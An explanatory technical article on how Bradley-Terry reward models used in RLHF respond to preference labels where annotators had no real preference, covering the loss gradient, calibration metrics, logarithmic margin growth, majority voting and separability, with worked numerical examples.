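# How Bradley-Terry reward models behave on coin-flip preference labels

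## What is a Bradley-Terry reward model, and what is a coin-flip label?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train AI assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The most common kind, the Bradley-Terry reward model, is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone, often a paid annotator, has labeled one as better. Many of these labels record a clear preference, but when the annotator could as easily have chosen the other answer, the label is close to a coin flip.

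Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a standard recipe that relies on this fact. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect annotators' preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Annotators cannot judge every new answer during that last step, so the reward model scores the answers instead, and any errors it has learned pass into the assistant.

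### How annotators produce the pairs

For *Llama 2* (2023), its family of open language models, Meta had annotators write a prompt and compare two answers from different variants of the model. Annotators had to choose one answer and rate how strongly they preferred it, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered over a million comparisons this way.

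Other projects use different scales. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the annotator's rating to a winner and a loser before training, so you often can't tell from the finished reward model which scale was used.

### From scores to probabilities

Bradley and Terry gave every competitor a positive strength p and set the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Reward models use scores that can be negative, so one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

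P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the brackets is the reward margin: the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other answer to the same prompt.

| Reward margin | Odds | Probability that the higher-scored answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
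| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 7 and 5 give the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 1,002 and 1,000. Because both answers in an ordinary pair belong to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted probability. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

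To fit the model, developers look for network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of the negative log-likelihood

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the labelled winner 2 points above the other response, and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 points below. Lambert notes that most developers train for only one epoch (one pass over the data) to avoid overfitting.

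A reward model has far less data about each item than the sports tables that use the same formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, which ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One random verdict hardly matters there, because thousands of others average it out. An answer in a reward-modelling dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once, so its score has to come from features of the text that it shares with other answers rather than from its own record of wins.

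Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions under which the formula describes annotators. Every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. Two answers of equal utility then each win half the time. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore represent a coin flip as a pair with a margin of zero, but in practice we can't tell from a single recorded choice that a pair is one of these.

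### Calibration and its three measures

Because the margin translates into a probability, we can check it against annotators' choices. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, then among all the pairs where it gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should have picked that answer about 70% of the time.

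*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, describes the expected calibration error as a common measure of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being preferred on 100 pairs, and annotators chose it on 70 of them, the gap for that bin is 0.20. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) both use ten bins, which is a common choice. If the preferred answer in each pair is always listed in the same position, the outcome is always the same, so *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once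 in each order and with the label reversed.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. A 90% prediction has a loss of 0.11 if it matches the label and 2.30 if it doesn't. Here, cross-entropy is the training loss computed on pairs that the model did not train on.

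Expected calibration error can disagree with the Brier score and cross-entropy. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has an expected calibration error of zero on pairs entered in both orders, but it is useless because it never separates good answers from bad. Its Brier score of 0.25 and cross-entropy of 0.69 reflect this, since both also improve when a model separates them correctly. On pairs that really are even, however, 50% is the best possible prediction. A model with a margin of 2 on every such pair would predict 88% and be right half the time, for a calibration error of 0.38, a Brier score of 0.39 and a cross-entropy of 1.13.

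### What makes a label a coin flip

A coin-flip label is a preference label on a pair for which the annotator was about equally likely to choose either answer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reprints a likely example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt asks for the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer is an on-topic but repetitive list of themes, which describes Oliver as a victim of society and then as a victim of his situation. The other is connected prose that reduces the book to homelessness and poverty and digresses into what parents want for their children. An annotator who cares about coverage will lean towards the list, but one who wants an explanation in sentences may prefer the prose, and a single annotator may well want both. The annotator had to choose one answer, and the dataset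 records the list as the winner.

Ten reward models trained on that dataset gave the labelled winner an average margin of 0.0 over the other response, with a standard deviation of 0.36 between models. This average margin across models trained on the same data is called preference strength. A preference strength of zero is consistent with an evenly matched pair, but it is weak evidence of one, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

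Asking the same person twice is more direct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side on 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) they had first called "much better" and 17 of the 29 pairs (59%) they had called "slightly better". With only 29 pairs, the 59% rate is consistent with both pure chance (50%) and the 74% rate. It could also come from people who do lean towards one answer, since someone who picks one answer 71% of the time, choosing independently each time, would repeat their choice 59% of the time. "Slightly better" pairs are probably a mixture of weak preferences and true coin flips.

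Survey researchers met the same problem long before RLHF. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which many respondents, asked the same political question months apart, gave what amounted to random answers. Such replies are called non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people form on the spot from whatever seems salient. If an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, they consider that a weak preference and think training on it is defensible. That preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of 1.1, whereas a non-attitude has no margin to recover.

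### Forced choice as a source of random labels

Many coin-flip labels exist only because the interface makes annotators pick an answer even when they have no preference. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that an annotator who would have called a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The share of labels favoring A is then the share of annotators who prefer A plus half the share who would have called a tie. If 35% of annotators prefer A, 25% prefer B and 40% see no difference, then 55% of the labels favor A and 45% favor B, but 40% of all the labels are random.

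There is still a case for forcing a choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), which describes a dataset from NVIDIA, deliberately left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from avoiding a decision and make them look harder at small differences. This worked to some extent. Annotators had also rated each answer separately for helpfulness, and they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. The equal-probability assumption is therefore too pessimistic for many pairs that look tied on a coarse scale, though it may be about right for the rest.

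Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *SoliReward*, a study of reward models for video generation. They argue that forcing people to break ties between clips of similar quality adds noise. Their five annotators agreed less when comparing two clips than when passing or failing one clip at a time. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for single clips. However, the comparison figure covers all pairs, not just the close ones, so the result shows that pairwise judgement is hard but does not show that forced ties are the reason.

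*Llama 2* gives more direct evidence, because its annotators marked when they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the human choice on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set and on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". For the safety reward model, on the safety test set, the figures were 94.3% and 55.3%. Since both models did well where annotators were confident, general weakness is unlikely to explain their near-50% accuracy on the unsure pairs.

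Coin-flip labels can also be biased, because something other than quality may decide a close comparison. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The imbalance was especially marked among slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%). Wang and colleagues suspect a recency effect, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

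AI judges, which now supply much of the preference data, behave similarly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models rated answers on a ten-point scale and also chose between them in pairs. The average ratings of the two sides differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was significant. Both judges still picked winners when made to choose, but on many questions where the ratings were nearly equal, the winner changed from one run to the next.

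### Wrong labels and divided pairs

A wrong label differs from a coin-flip label because it contradicts a clear preference. Suppose one answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the other names Sydney, and an annotator who means to choose Canberra hits the wrong button. Collecting more labels for that pair would correct the error, because most annotators would not make the same mistake, whereas more labels on a coin-flip pair only bring the count closer to half and half.

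On a divided pair, annotators hold firm but opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some annotators want the detail and others want brevity. Even if each annotator chose the same way every time, the pooled labels would still look random. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement they studied to taste and unclear prompts, not to error.

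A reward model that sees only pooled labels cannot distinguish coin-flip pairs from divided pairs, on which annotators hold opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous forced choices. It describes a pair by three quantities: the average direction of preference μ, which runs from −1 to 1; the persistent disagreement between annotators τ; and the share α of responses that are really ties, refusals or abstentions. If ties fall either way with equal probability, a forced choice yields "A" with probability (1 + μ)/2. This probability doesn't depend on τ or α, so no number of such labels can determine them. An even split (μ = 0) could come from identical people who each choose at random (τ = 0, α = 0), two equal camps with fixed, opposite preferences (τ = 1, α = 0), or a population in which everybody sees a tie (τ = 0, α = 1).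 The first and third cases produce coin-flip labels. The second is a divided pair, for which a developer might want to serve each group differently instead of treating the split as noise.

### One label per pair

Most public datasets do not preserve how annotators split on a pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for preference data that kept each annotator's judgement and found little. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, which HelpSteer2-Preference is based on, originally included only averaged scores, without annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues later released its individual annotations. They report that when several people judge a pair, the standard practice is to take the majority vote.

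Majority voting does little to reveal coin-flip labels, because three annotators who each choose at random always produce a majority and are unanimous one time in four. More careful processing can hide the randomness further. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements on each pair and averaged the three most similar, to keep outliers from interfering. They then dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. But if five annotators each choose at random between rating one response "slightly better" and rating the other "slightly better", at least three of them must agree. The three most similar judgements are then identical, so the pair stays in the dataset as a consistent slight preference.

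Reward models are usually trained on hard labels, which give the winning answer a target probability of 1. A pair that annotators split 51 to 49 therefore gets the same target as one they split 99 to 1. A soft label, such as the share of annotators who preferred an answer, would distinguish the two pairs.

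## What does the training loss do with one pair that has no right answer?

Suppose an annotator had to choose between two equally good answers, A and B, and picked A. The reward margin of A over B, m, should be zero because neither answer is better. Training may pull m back to zero or drive it upwards without limit, depending on how many labels the dataset holds for the pair and how developers store them.

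### The push from one label

A label in favour of A contributes a loss of −log σ(m). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is

σ(m) − 1 = −σ(−m),

and gradient descent moves m in the opposite direction to the derivative. The label therefore pushes the margin up with strength σ(−m), which is the probability that the model still gives to the losing answer. A label in favour of B pushes the margin down with strength σ(m).

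At a margin of zero, the push is 0.5 whichever answer the label favors. A label for A produces a push of 0.12 when A is 2 points ahead, 0.018 when A is 4 points ahead, and 0.88 when A is 2 points behind. The formula has no term for answer quality or annotator confidence, so a coin-flip label and a considered judgement produce the same push at the same margin.

A reward model computes both scores from shared weights, so training can change m only by changing those weights. The size of an update therefore also depends on how strongly the weights affect the difference between the scores. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the gradient for one pair as σ(m) − 1 times the gradient of the score difference. They relate the gradient of the score difference to the distance between the two answers' representations, the vectors that the network computes just before it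 outputs a score. In the final layer, the size of the pair's gradient is exactly σ(−m) times this distance. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper limit proportional to the distance, assuming that the network is sufficiently smooth. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradients within each group grew with distance.

Coin-flip pairs can lie at either end of this range. If B is a light paraphrase of A, the distance is small and the label hardly changes the weights. The two *Oliver Twist* answers, a list and a piece of prose, are probably much further apart, so a label with almost no information would produce a large update. If training changes only the final layer, one step raises m by the learning rate times σ(−m) times the square of the distance. Doubling the distance at the same margin therefore quadruples the increase in m.

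We can isolate the effect of the labels by setting this factor to 1 and letting m change freely, as if no other pair used the same weights.

### Many labels on the same pair

Now let many annotators judge the same two answers independently, and keep every label. If a share p of the labels favours A, the average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

The labels for A push the margin up and the labels for B push it down, so the average push is p σ(−m) − (1 − p) σ(m), which simplifies to p − σ(m). It vanishes when the model's probability equals the share of labels, which happens at

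m = log(p / (1 − p)).

The push falls steadily as the score difference m rises, so the loss has only one minimum. When 75% of the labels favor one answer, the minimum is where that answer scores 1.1 higher than the other. When the labels split evenly, it is where the two scores are equal. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on choosing which answers to compare, derives the same form for the expected gradient over a dataset: the true preference probability minus the model's probability, times the gradient of the score difference.

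Suppose the margin is 2 and the pair has ten labels, five for each answer. The five labels for A push the margin up with a combined strength of only 0.6, because the model already scores A higher. The five for B push it down with a combined strength of 4.4. The margin therefore falls until it reaches zero, where the two pushes are equal. A margin of −2 rises to zero in the same way.

Contradictory labels on the same pair pull the reward difference back to zero, so the common claim that random labels push rewards apart is wrong for this case. At zero, the loss is 0.69 per label, and no setting of the weights can reduce it.

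This good behaviour extends to whole datasets if they contain enough comparisons among a fixed set of answers. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates a standard result for this setting, where each pair of answers also has a fixed chance of being compared. If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. Reward-modelling datasets grow differently, since developers usually add new prompts and answers instead of more labels on the old ones.

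### One label and no opposition

With a single label for A, the push on the margin is σ(−m) and nothing opposes it. This push is positive at every finite m, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin rises, and no finite margin minimizes it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, where they explain that a hard label sets a target probability of 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula yields only at an infinite reward difference.

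The single label is unbiased because its push at m = 0, averaged over both possible outcomes of the flip, is zero, just as with many labels. But the dataset records only one flip, and each later epoch applies the same outcome again. If an annotator instead judged the pair afresh each time training returned to it, the pushes would largely cancel over time.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss developers compute from one label with the loss they would expect from many. For a single pair, the two differ by (1 − p)m, where m is the margin and p is the true chance that an annotator picks the labelled winner. On a coin-flip pair, this is half the margin. At a margin of 4, for example, the training loss on the pair is 0.02 but the expected loss on a fresh label is 2.02, so a developer can't tell from the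 training loss that the margin is wrong.

Long before reward models existed, Ernst Zermelo (1929) and Lester Ford (1957) worked out when the Bradley-Terry model has a finite best fit. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the competitor it beat. A finite fit that is unique, up to adding the same constant to every score, exists exactly when one can follow arrows from any competitor to any other. A competitor that never loses violates this condition. If it beats all the others, its best-fitting score is infinite, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes.

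In a sports league, the condition usually holds after enough games. In a dataset with one label per pair, the graph for each prompt is typically a single arrow from one answer to another, with no path back. A second label that disagrees with the first adds an arrow in the other direction. A third answer can also create a path back. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the arrows form a loop and the best fit gives all three answers equal scores. Three fair coin-flip labels form a loop with a probability of one in four. Otherwise they form a ranking that looks consistent, and the optimal margins are infinite.

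Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. An answer's score is a scaled log-ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The proof assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Then the ratio that favours each labelled winner goes to infinity at every optimum. DPO's β setting is meant to keep the new model close to the original, but any positive β can only slow the ratio's approach to infinity.

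Their assumption of a separate parameter for each answer is unrealistic for a neural network. Fisch and colleagues reply that practical datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. This makes it plausible that a network could fit each label separately, but it doesn't show how close ordinary training comes to doing so.

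A pair on which 90% of annotators prefer A also has an infinite optimal margin when the dataset holds one label for it. Its true margin is 2.2, however, so the early growth in the margin usually improves the model. On a coin-flip pair, the margin starts at its true value of 0 if the scores start out equal, and every training step moves it further away.

### How fast the margin grows

An infinite optimum does not mean that margins become enormous in practice, because the push weakens as the margin rises. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps, and make the steps small enough to treat as continuous. With one label, the margin follows

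dm/dt = σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating gives m + e^m = t + C. If the margin starts at zero, then C = 1, and

m + e^m = t + 1.

For large t the exponential dominates the left side, so m is close to log t.

| Training time t | Margin m | Probability given to A | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 |
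| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.0010 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin, which reaches 10 at a t of about 22,000 and 20 at almost 500 million. The model is already badly overconfident at t = 10, when it gives A a 90% chance although the true chance is 50%.

The table shows the shape of the margin's growth, but a developer can't use it to predict the margin after, say, three epochs, because t is not measured in epochs. In the final-layer example, the squared distance between the representations multiplies t, so doubling the distance adds about 1.4 to the margin late in training.

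If a pair has a true margin of 2.2 and its label picks the favoured response, its learned margin reaches 2.2 at about t = 10. If a coin-flip pair's margin moves at the same speed, it is then 2.2 away from its correct value of 0. No single stopping time fits both pairs correctly, and a developer who stops early to limit the error on the coin-flip pair leaves the clear one underfitted.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the logarithmic law. The result applies to linear models trained by gradient descent with losses such as the logistic loss, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. The data must be separable, meaning some setting of the weights gets every training label right. The weights then grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps, the margin of every training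 example goes to infinity, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem can be applied to a reward model by training only the final layer and treating each pair as one data point, the difference between its two representations. If none of these differences is a linear combination of the others, some setting of the weights fits every label, whatever the coin flips were. This requires at least as many dimensions as pairs. Final layers typically have a few thousand dimensions, so they could not fit arbitrary labels on the million comparisons used for Llama 2. Developers usually train the earlier layers too, which lets the model fit far more labelings, but Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted setting.

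A penalty on large scores gives the margin a finite optimum. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recommends a prior on the scores, which acts as such a penalty, for rankings that would otherwise diverge. The optimum is still not correct. If we add 0.05m² to the loss from one coin-flip label, the optimal margin is about 1.6, which gives the labelled winner an 84% chance instead of 50%.

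### Two, three or five labels

With several labels on the pair, the optimal reward gap is infinite if the annotators all agree, as it is with a single label, and finite otherwise. If n annotators each flip a fair coin, they all choose A with probability 2^(−n) and all choose B with the same probability, so they agree with probability 2^(1−n).

| Labels on a coin-flip pair | Chance of unanimity | Size of the optimal margin if the labels are not unanimous |
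|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | n/a |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.41 (3 to 2) or 1.39 (4 to 1) |
| 10 | 0.2% | between 0 (5 to 5) and 2.20 (9 to 1) |

A second label removes the infinite optimum half of the time, but small samples remain poor guides to the true probability. A 2-to-1 split leads the model to give one answer a 67% chance on a pair that is actually even. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points for an even pair takes 97 labels at 95% confidence, or 34 at 75% confidence. A share between 40% and 60% corresponds to a margin of at most 0.41 in either direction, so some error remains even with 97 labels. Lin and colleagues consider labelling on this scale too expensive.

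Developers who collect several labels per pair can lose the benefit by taking a majority vote. If three labels split 2 to 1, the optimal margin is log 2, or about 0.69. A majority vote replaces them with one hard label for the winner, which removes the only label pushing the margin down, so the optimal margin becomes infinite. A vote among any odd number of annotators produces a hard label, so paying for five annotators instead of one still leaves the optimal margin infinite on a coin-flip pair. A soft label of 2/3 keeps the optimum at 0.69 because its loss equals the average loss over the three original labels.

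Majority voting does help with wrong labels, where there is a right answer for the majority to find.

### One comparison among a thousand

Zhu and colleagues show how a single label can spoil a model otherwise fitted on plenty of data. They simplify reward modelling to a problem with three options, or "arms", each with its own adjustable reward. The true rewards are 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arms 2 and 3, so under the Bradley-Terry model arm 1 should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has a thousand comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2, but only one of arm 1 with arm 3.

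The thousand comparisons fix the margin between arms 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1, with a typical sampling error of about 0.07. Arm 1 has a 73% chance of winning the lone comparison with arm 3, which makes its fitted margin over arm 3 infinite. If arm 3 wins, as it does 27% of the time, the margin is infinite in the other direction. The model then ranks arm 3 above everything else, and an assistant trained to maximise the reward would settle on an option worth nothing. The preference for arm 1 over arm 3 is moderate here, but if the two were truly equal, the fitted margin would still be infinite and equally likely to favour either arm.

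Their theorem extends this example to loss on new comparisons. For any fixed number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-arm problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected cross-entropy of the fitted rewards exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and arms 1 and 2 otherwise. Arms 1 and 3 are then compared exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and arm 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Multiplying the two gives 0.09. This figure is conservative because an infinite margin in favour of arm 1 also produces an infinite expected loss, given that arm 3 should win 27% of the time.

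The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each arm has its own reward, which shares nothing with the rewards of other arms.
- The rewards have no upper or lower limit.
- Training continues all the way to the optimum.
- The rare comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so that it still happens about once.

The last assumption explains why the theorem is compatible with the convergence result for large datasets, which assumes that the chance of each comparison stays fixed. It is also the most realistic of the four, because nearly every pair in a reward-modelling dataset resembles the single comparison with arm 3.

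Full optimisation is much less realistic. With n = 1,000, a margin of M in the wrong direction raises the average loss by only about 0.73M/1,000, because the affected comparison is rare. Raising the average loss by 1 would take a margin of around 1,370, which under the logarithmic law would need a training time with about 600 digits. The theorem correctly describes what minimising the training loss leads to in the limit, but no training run gets near the arbitrarily large losses in its conclusion. A moderate error repeated across many pairs is the more practical danger. If every pair in a dataset were a coin flip with a margin of 6.9, the expected loss on fresh labels would be 3.5 instead of 0.69.

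Zhu and colleagues also calculate what happens after one gradient step from equal rewards. Each arm's reward moves in proportion to its net score, which is its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and loses its only comparison with arm 3. Arm 1's net score is 461 and arm 3's is 1, so the model still ranks arm 1 first by a wide margin. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason that stopping after an epoch or two works well. However, arm 1 stays first because it has been compared so many times. When each answer appears in only one comparison, every winner has a net score of 1 and every loser has −1, so one step gives a coin-flip pair the same margin as a clear one.

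Zhu and colleagues' experiments agree with the direction of the theory. In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms, cross-entropy on the full set of comparisons rose as training with the standard loss went on. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF, using labels generated from a larger reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Cross-entropy on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two epochs. We would expect this rise if the models were memorising random outcomes, but the experiment did not separately measure margins on evenly matched pairs. Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's predictions.

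### Preferences that only look certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, also reach an infinite margin, but they start from a preference that really is deterministic, with everyone choosing A over B. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite reward difference. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the original language model, but no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite reward difference, so the optimal assistant never gives answer B.

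This may be tolerable when the preference really is certain. But, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, a small sample can make an uncertain preference look certain. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time (51%), and a single annotator always produces a unanimous sample. Coin-flip labels are the extreme case, where the data indicate a certain preference although none exists.

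Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three options, with one label for each of the three pairs and no contradictions among the labels. Over ten repetitions of 18,000 steps, the trained policy converged to choosing the top option with certainty at every penalty strength they tried. The experiment had one free parameter per option and no held-out data, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how a large network would behave.

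They also argue that an explicit reward model is safer than DPO in this respect. The reward model's optimal rewards are infinite whenever the observed preferences are all 0 or 1, but in practice training does not reach them, and developers often regularise the model too. They call this failure to fully minimise the loss underfitting, and regard it as crucial to keeping the final assistant close to the original model.

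Reward models are usually trained for only one epoch, which further limits how much the margin grows. The pair's label then changes the margin directly only once, and any other change comes from updates on other pairs that share its features.

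## How can contradictory labels on similar pairs push reward differences apart?

Opposing labels on the same pair pull its margin back to zero. When the labels are on two similar pairs, training can satisfy both by giving a large weight to some detail that differs between the pairs. Because the network computes every score from the same weights, any new pair in which that detail varies more strongly also gets a large margin.

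### A worked example with two pairs

For example, a reward model might have just two weights, w₁ and w₂, and score each answer as w₁ times one feature plus w₂ times a second. In both training pairs, answer A is a list and answer B is prose, which counts as a difference of 1 in the first feature. The second feature is a minor detail, such as how many exclamation marks the answer contains. The feature differences, A minus B, are (1, 0.1) for the first pair and (1, −0.1) for the second. The annotator has no preference on either pair, and happens to choose the list in the first and the prose in the second.

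The margin of A over B is w₁ + 0.1w₂ on the first pair and w₁ − 0.1w₂ on the second. If both weights start at zero, each label pushes with strength 0.5:

- The first label moves the weights by 0.5 × (1, 0.1) = (0.5, 0.05).
- The second label favours B, so it moves them by −0.5 × (1, −0.1) = (−0.5, 0.05).

The two gradients sum to (0, 0.1) because they cancel on the shared first feature and add on the second. The labelled winners' margins stay equal, so the cancellation continues at every later step, and w₁ remains at zero while w₂ grows.

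Giving both labelled winners a margin of 1 requires 0.1w₂ = 1, so w₂ must be 10. The model then gives each labelled winner only a 73% chance of winning its training pair. But on a new pair with a feature difference of (0, 1), such as two lists where the first has many more exclamation marks, the margin is 10, and the model gives the first list a better than 99.99% chance of winning. If annotators don't care about exclamation marks, the correct probability is 50%.

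Without the contradiction, the new pair's margin is small or zero. Training on the first pair alone until its margin is 1 gives weights of about (0.99, 0.10) and a margin of 0.1 on the new pair, which is about a hundredth of the margin produced by adding the second, opposing label. If both labels favour the list, the weights are (1, 0) and the new pair's margin is zero.

### Small details take longer to learn

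The model reaches w₂ = 10 slowly. Let t again be the learning rate times the number of steps, with small steps and the losses on the two pairs added together. The labelled winners' shared margin m then follows

dm/dt = 0.02 σ(−m).

The factor of 0.1 enters twice, because the gradient on w₂ and the effect of w₂ on the margin are both proportional to the size of the detail. When the two labels agree, the equation is dm/dt = 2σ(−m). Reaching the same margin therefore takes exactly 100 times as much training when the labels contradict each other. For a margin of 1, t is 136 instead of 1.4.

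A smaller detail needs a larger weight to separate the pairs, which makes the eventual inflation worse, but the weight also grows more slowly. The table below gives the margins at t = 100 for details of different sizes.

| Size of the detail in the training pairs | Margin on the training pairs | Margin on a new pair that differs by 1 in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
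| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed amount of training, the new pair's margin is greatest when the detail is just large enough for the training margins to have reached 2. A much smaller detail has little effect in that time. With no detail, the two pairs have identical features, so their labels act like two opposing labels on one pair and keep both margins at zero. Both margins also stay at zero in a model too small to represent the second feature.

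Contradictory labels therefore increase reward differences only if the model can represent a detail that separates the contradictory pairs and trains long enough to use it. Otherwise, they keep the differences small. Early in training, they do this even when the model can represent such a detail, because the labels cancel on the large shared feature before the small distinguishing one has any effect.

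### When no weights fit every label

The two labels in the example are separable. Suppose we add a third pair with a difference of (1, 0.2), on which the annotator chose the prose. Fitting the first two labels requires a positive w₂ more than ten times the size of w₁, which gives the list the higher reward in the third pair. No weights fit all three labels, so the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, about w₁ = −0.95 and w₂ = 3.4.

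The weights are now bounded, but they aren't small. Three meaningless labels still give the new pair a margin of 3.4, or a 97% probability. The weights get close to zero when a large number of pairs share the same features. With n coin-flip pairs whose details are +0.1 for half and −0.1 for the other half, the fitted w₂ typically differs from its true value of zero by about 20/√n, which is 2 for 100 pairs and 0.2 for 10,000.

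The same idea underlies Ford's condition for sports leagues. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and use known results on separability to work out when its estimated probabilities go to 0 or 1. In a league, each competitor has its own score, so only a loop of wins and losses can keep the probabilities from going to 0 or 1. A reward model's answers share features, so labels on entirely different prompts can also prevent this if no weights satisfy all of them.

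Most datasets probably contain some of each kind of conflict. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that any dataset divides in exactly one way into a separable part and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable part if some weights get it right without getting any other example wrong (a margin of exactly zero doesn't count as wrong). Gradient descent approaches a finite optimum along the directions that the remainder spans. If there is a separable part, the weights grow without limit in the perpendicular directions, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

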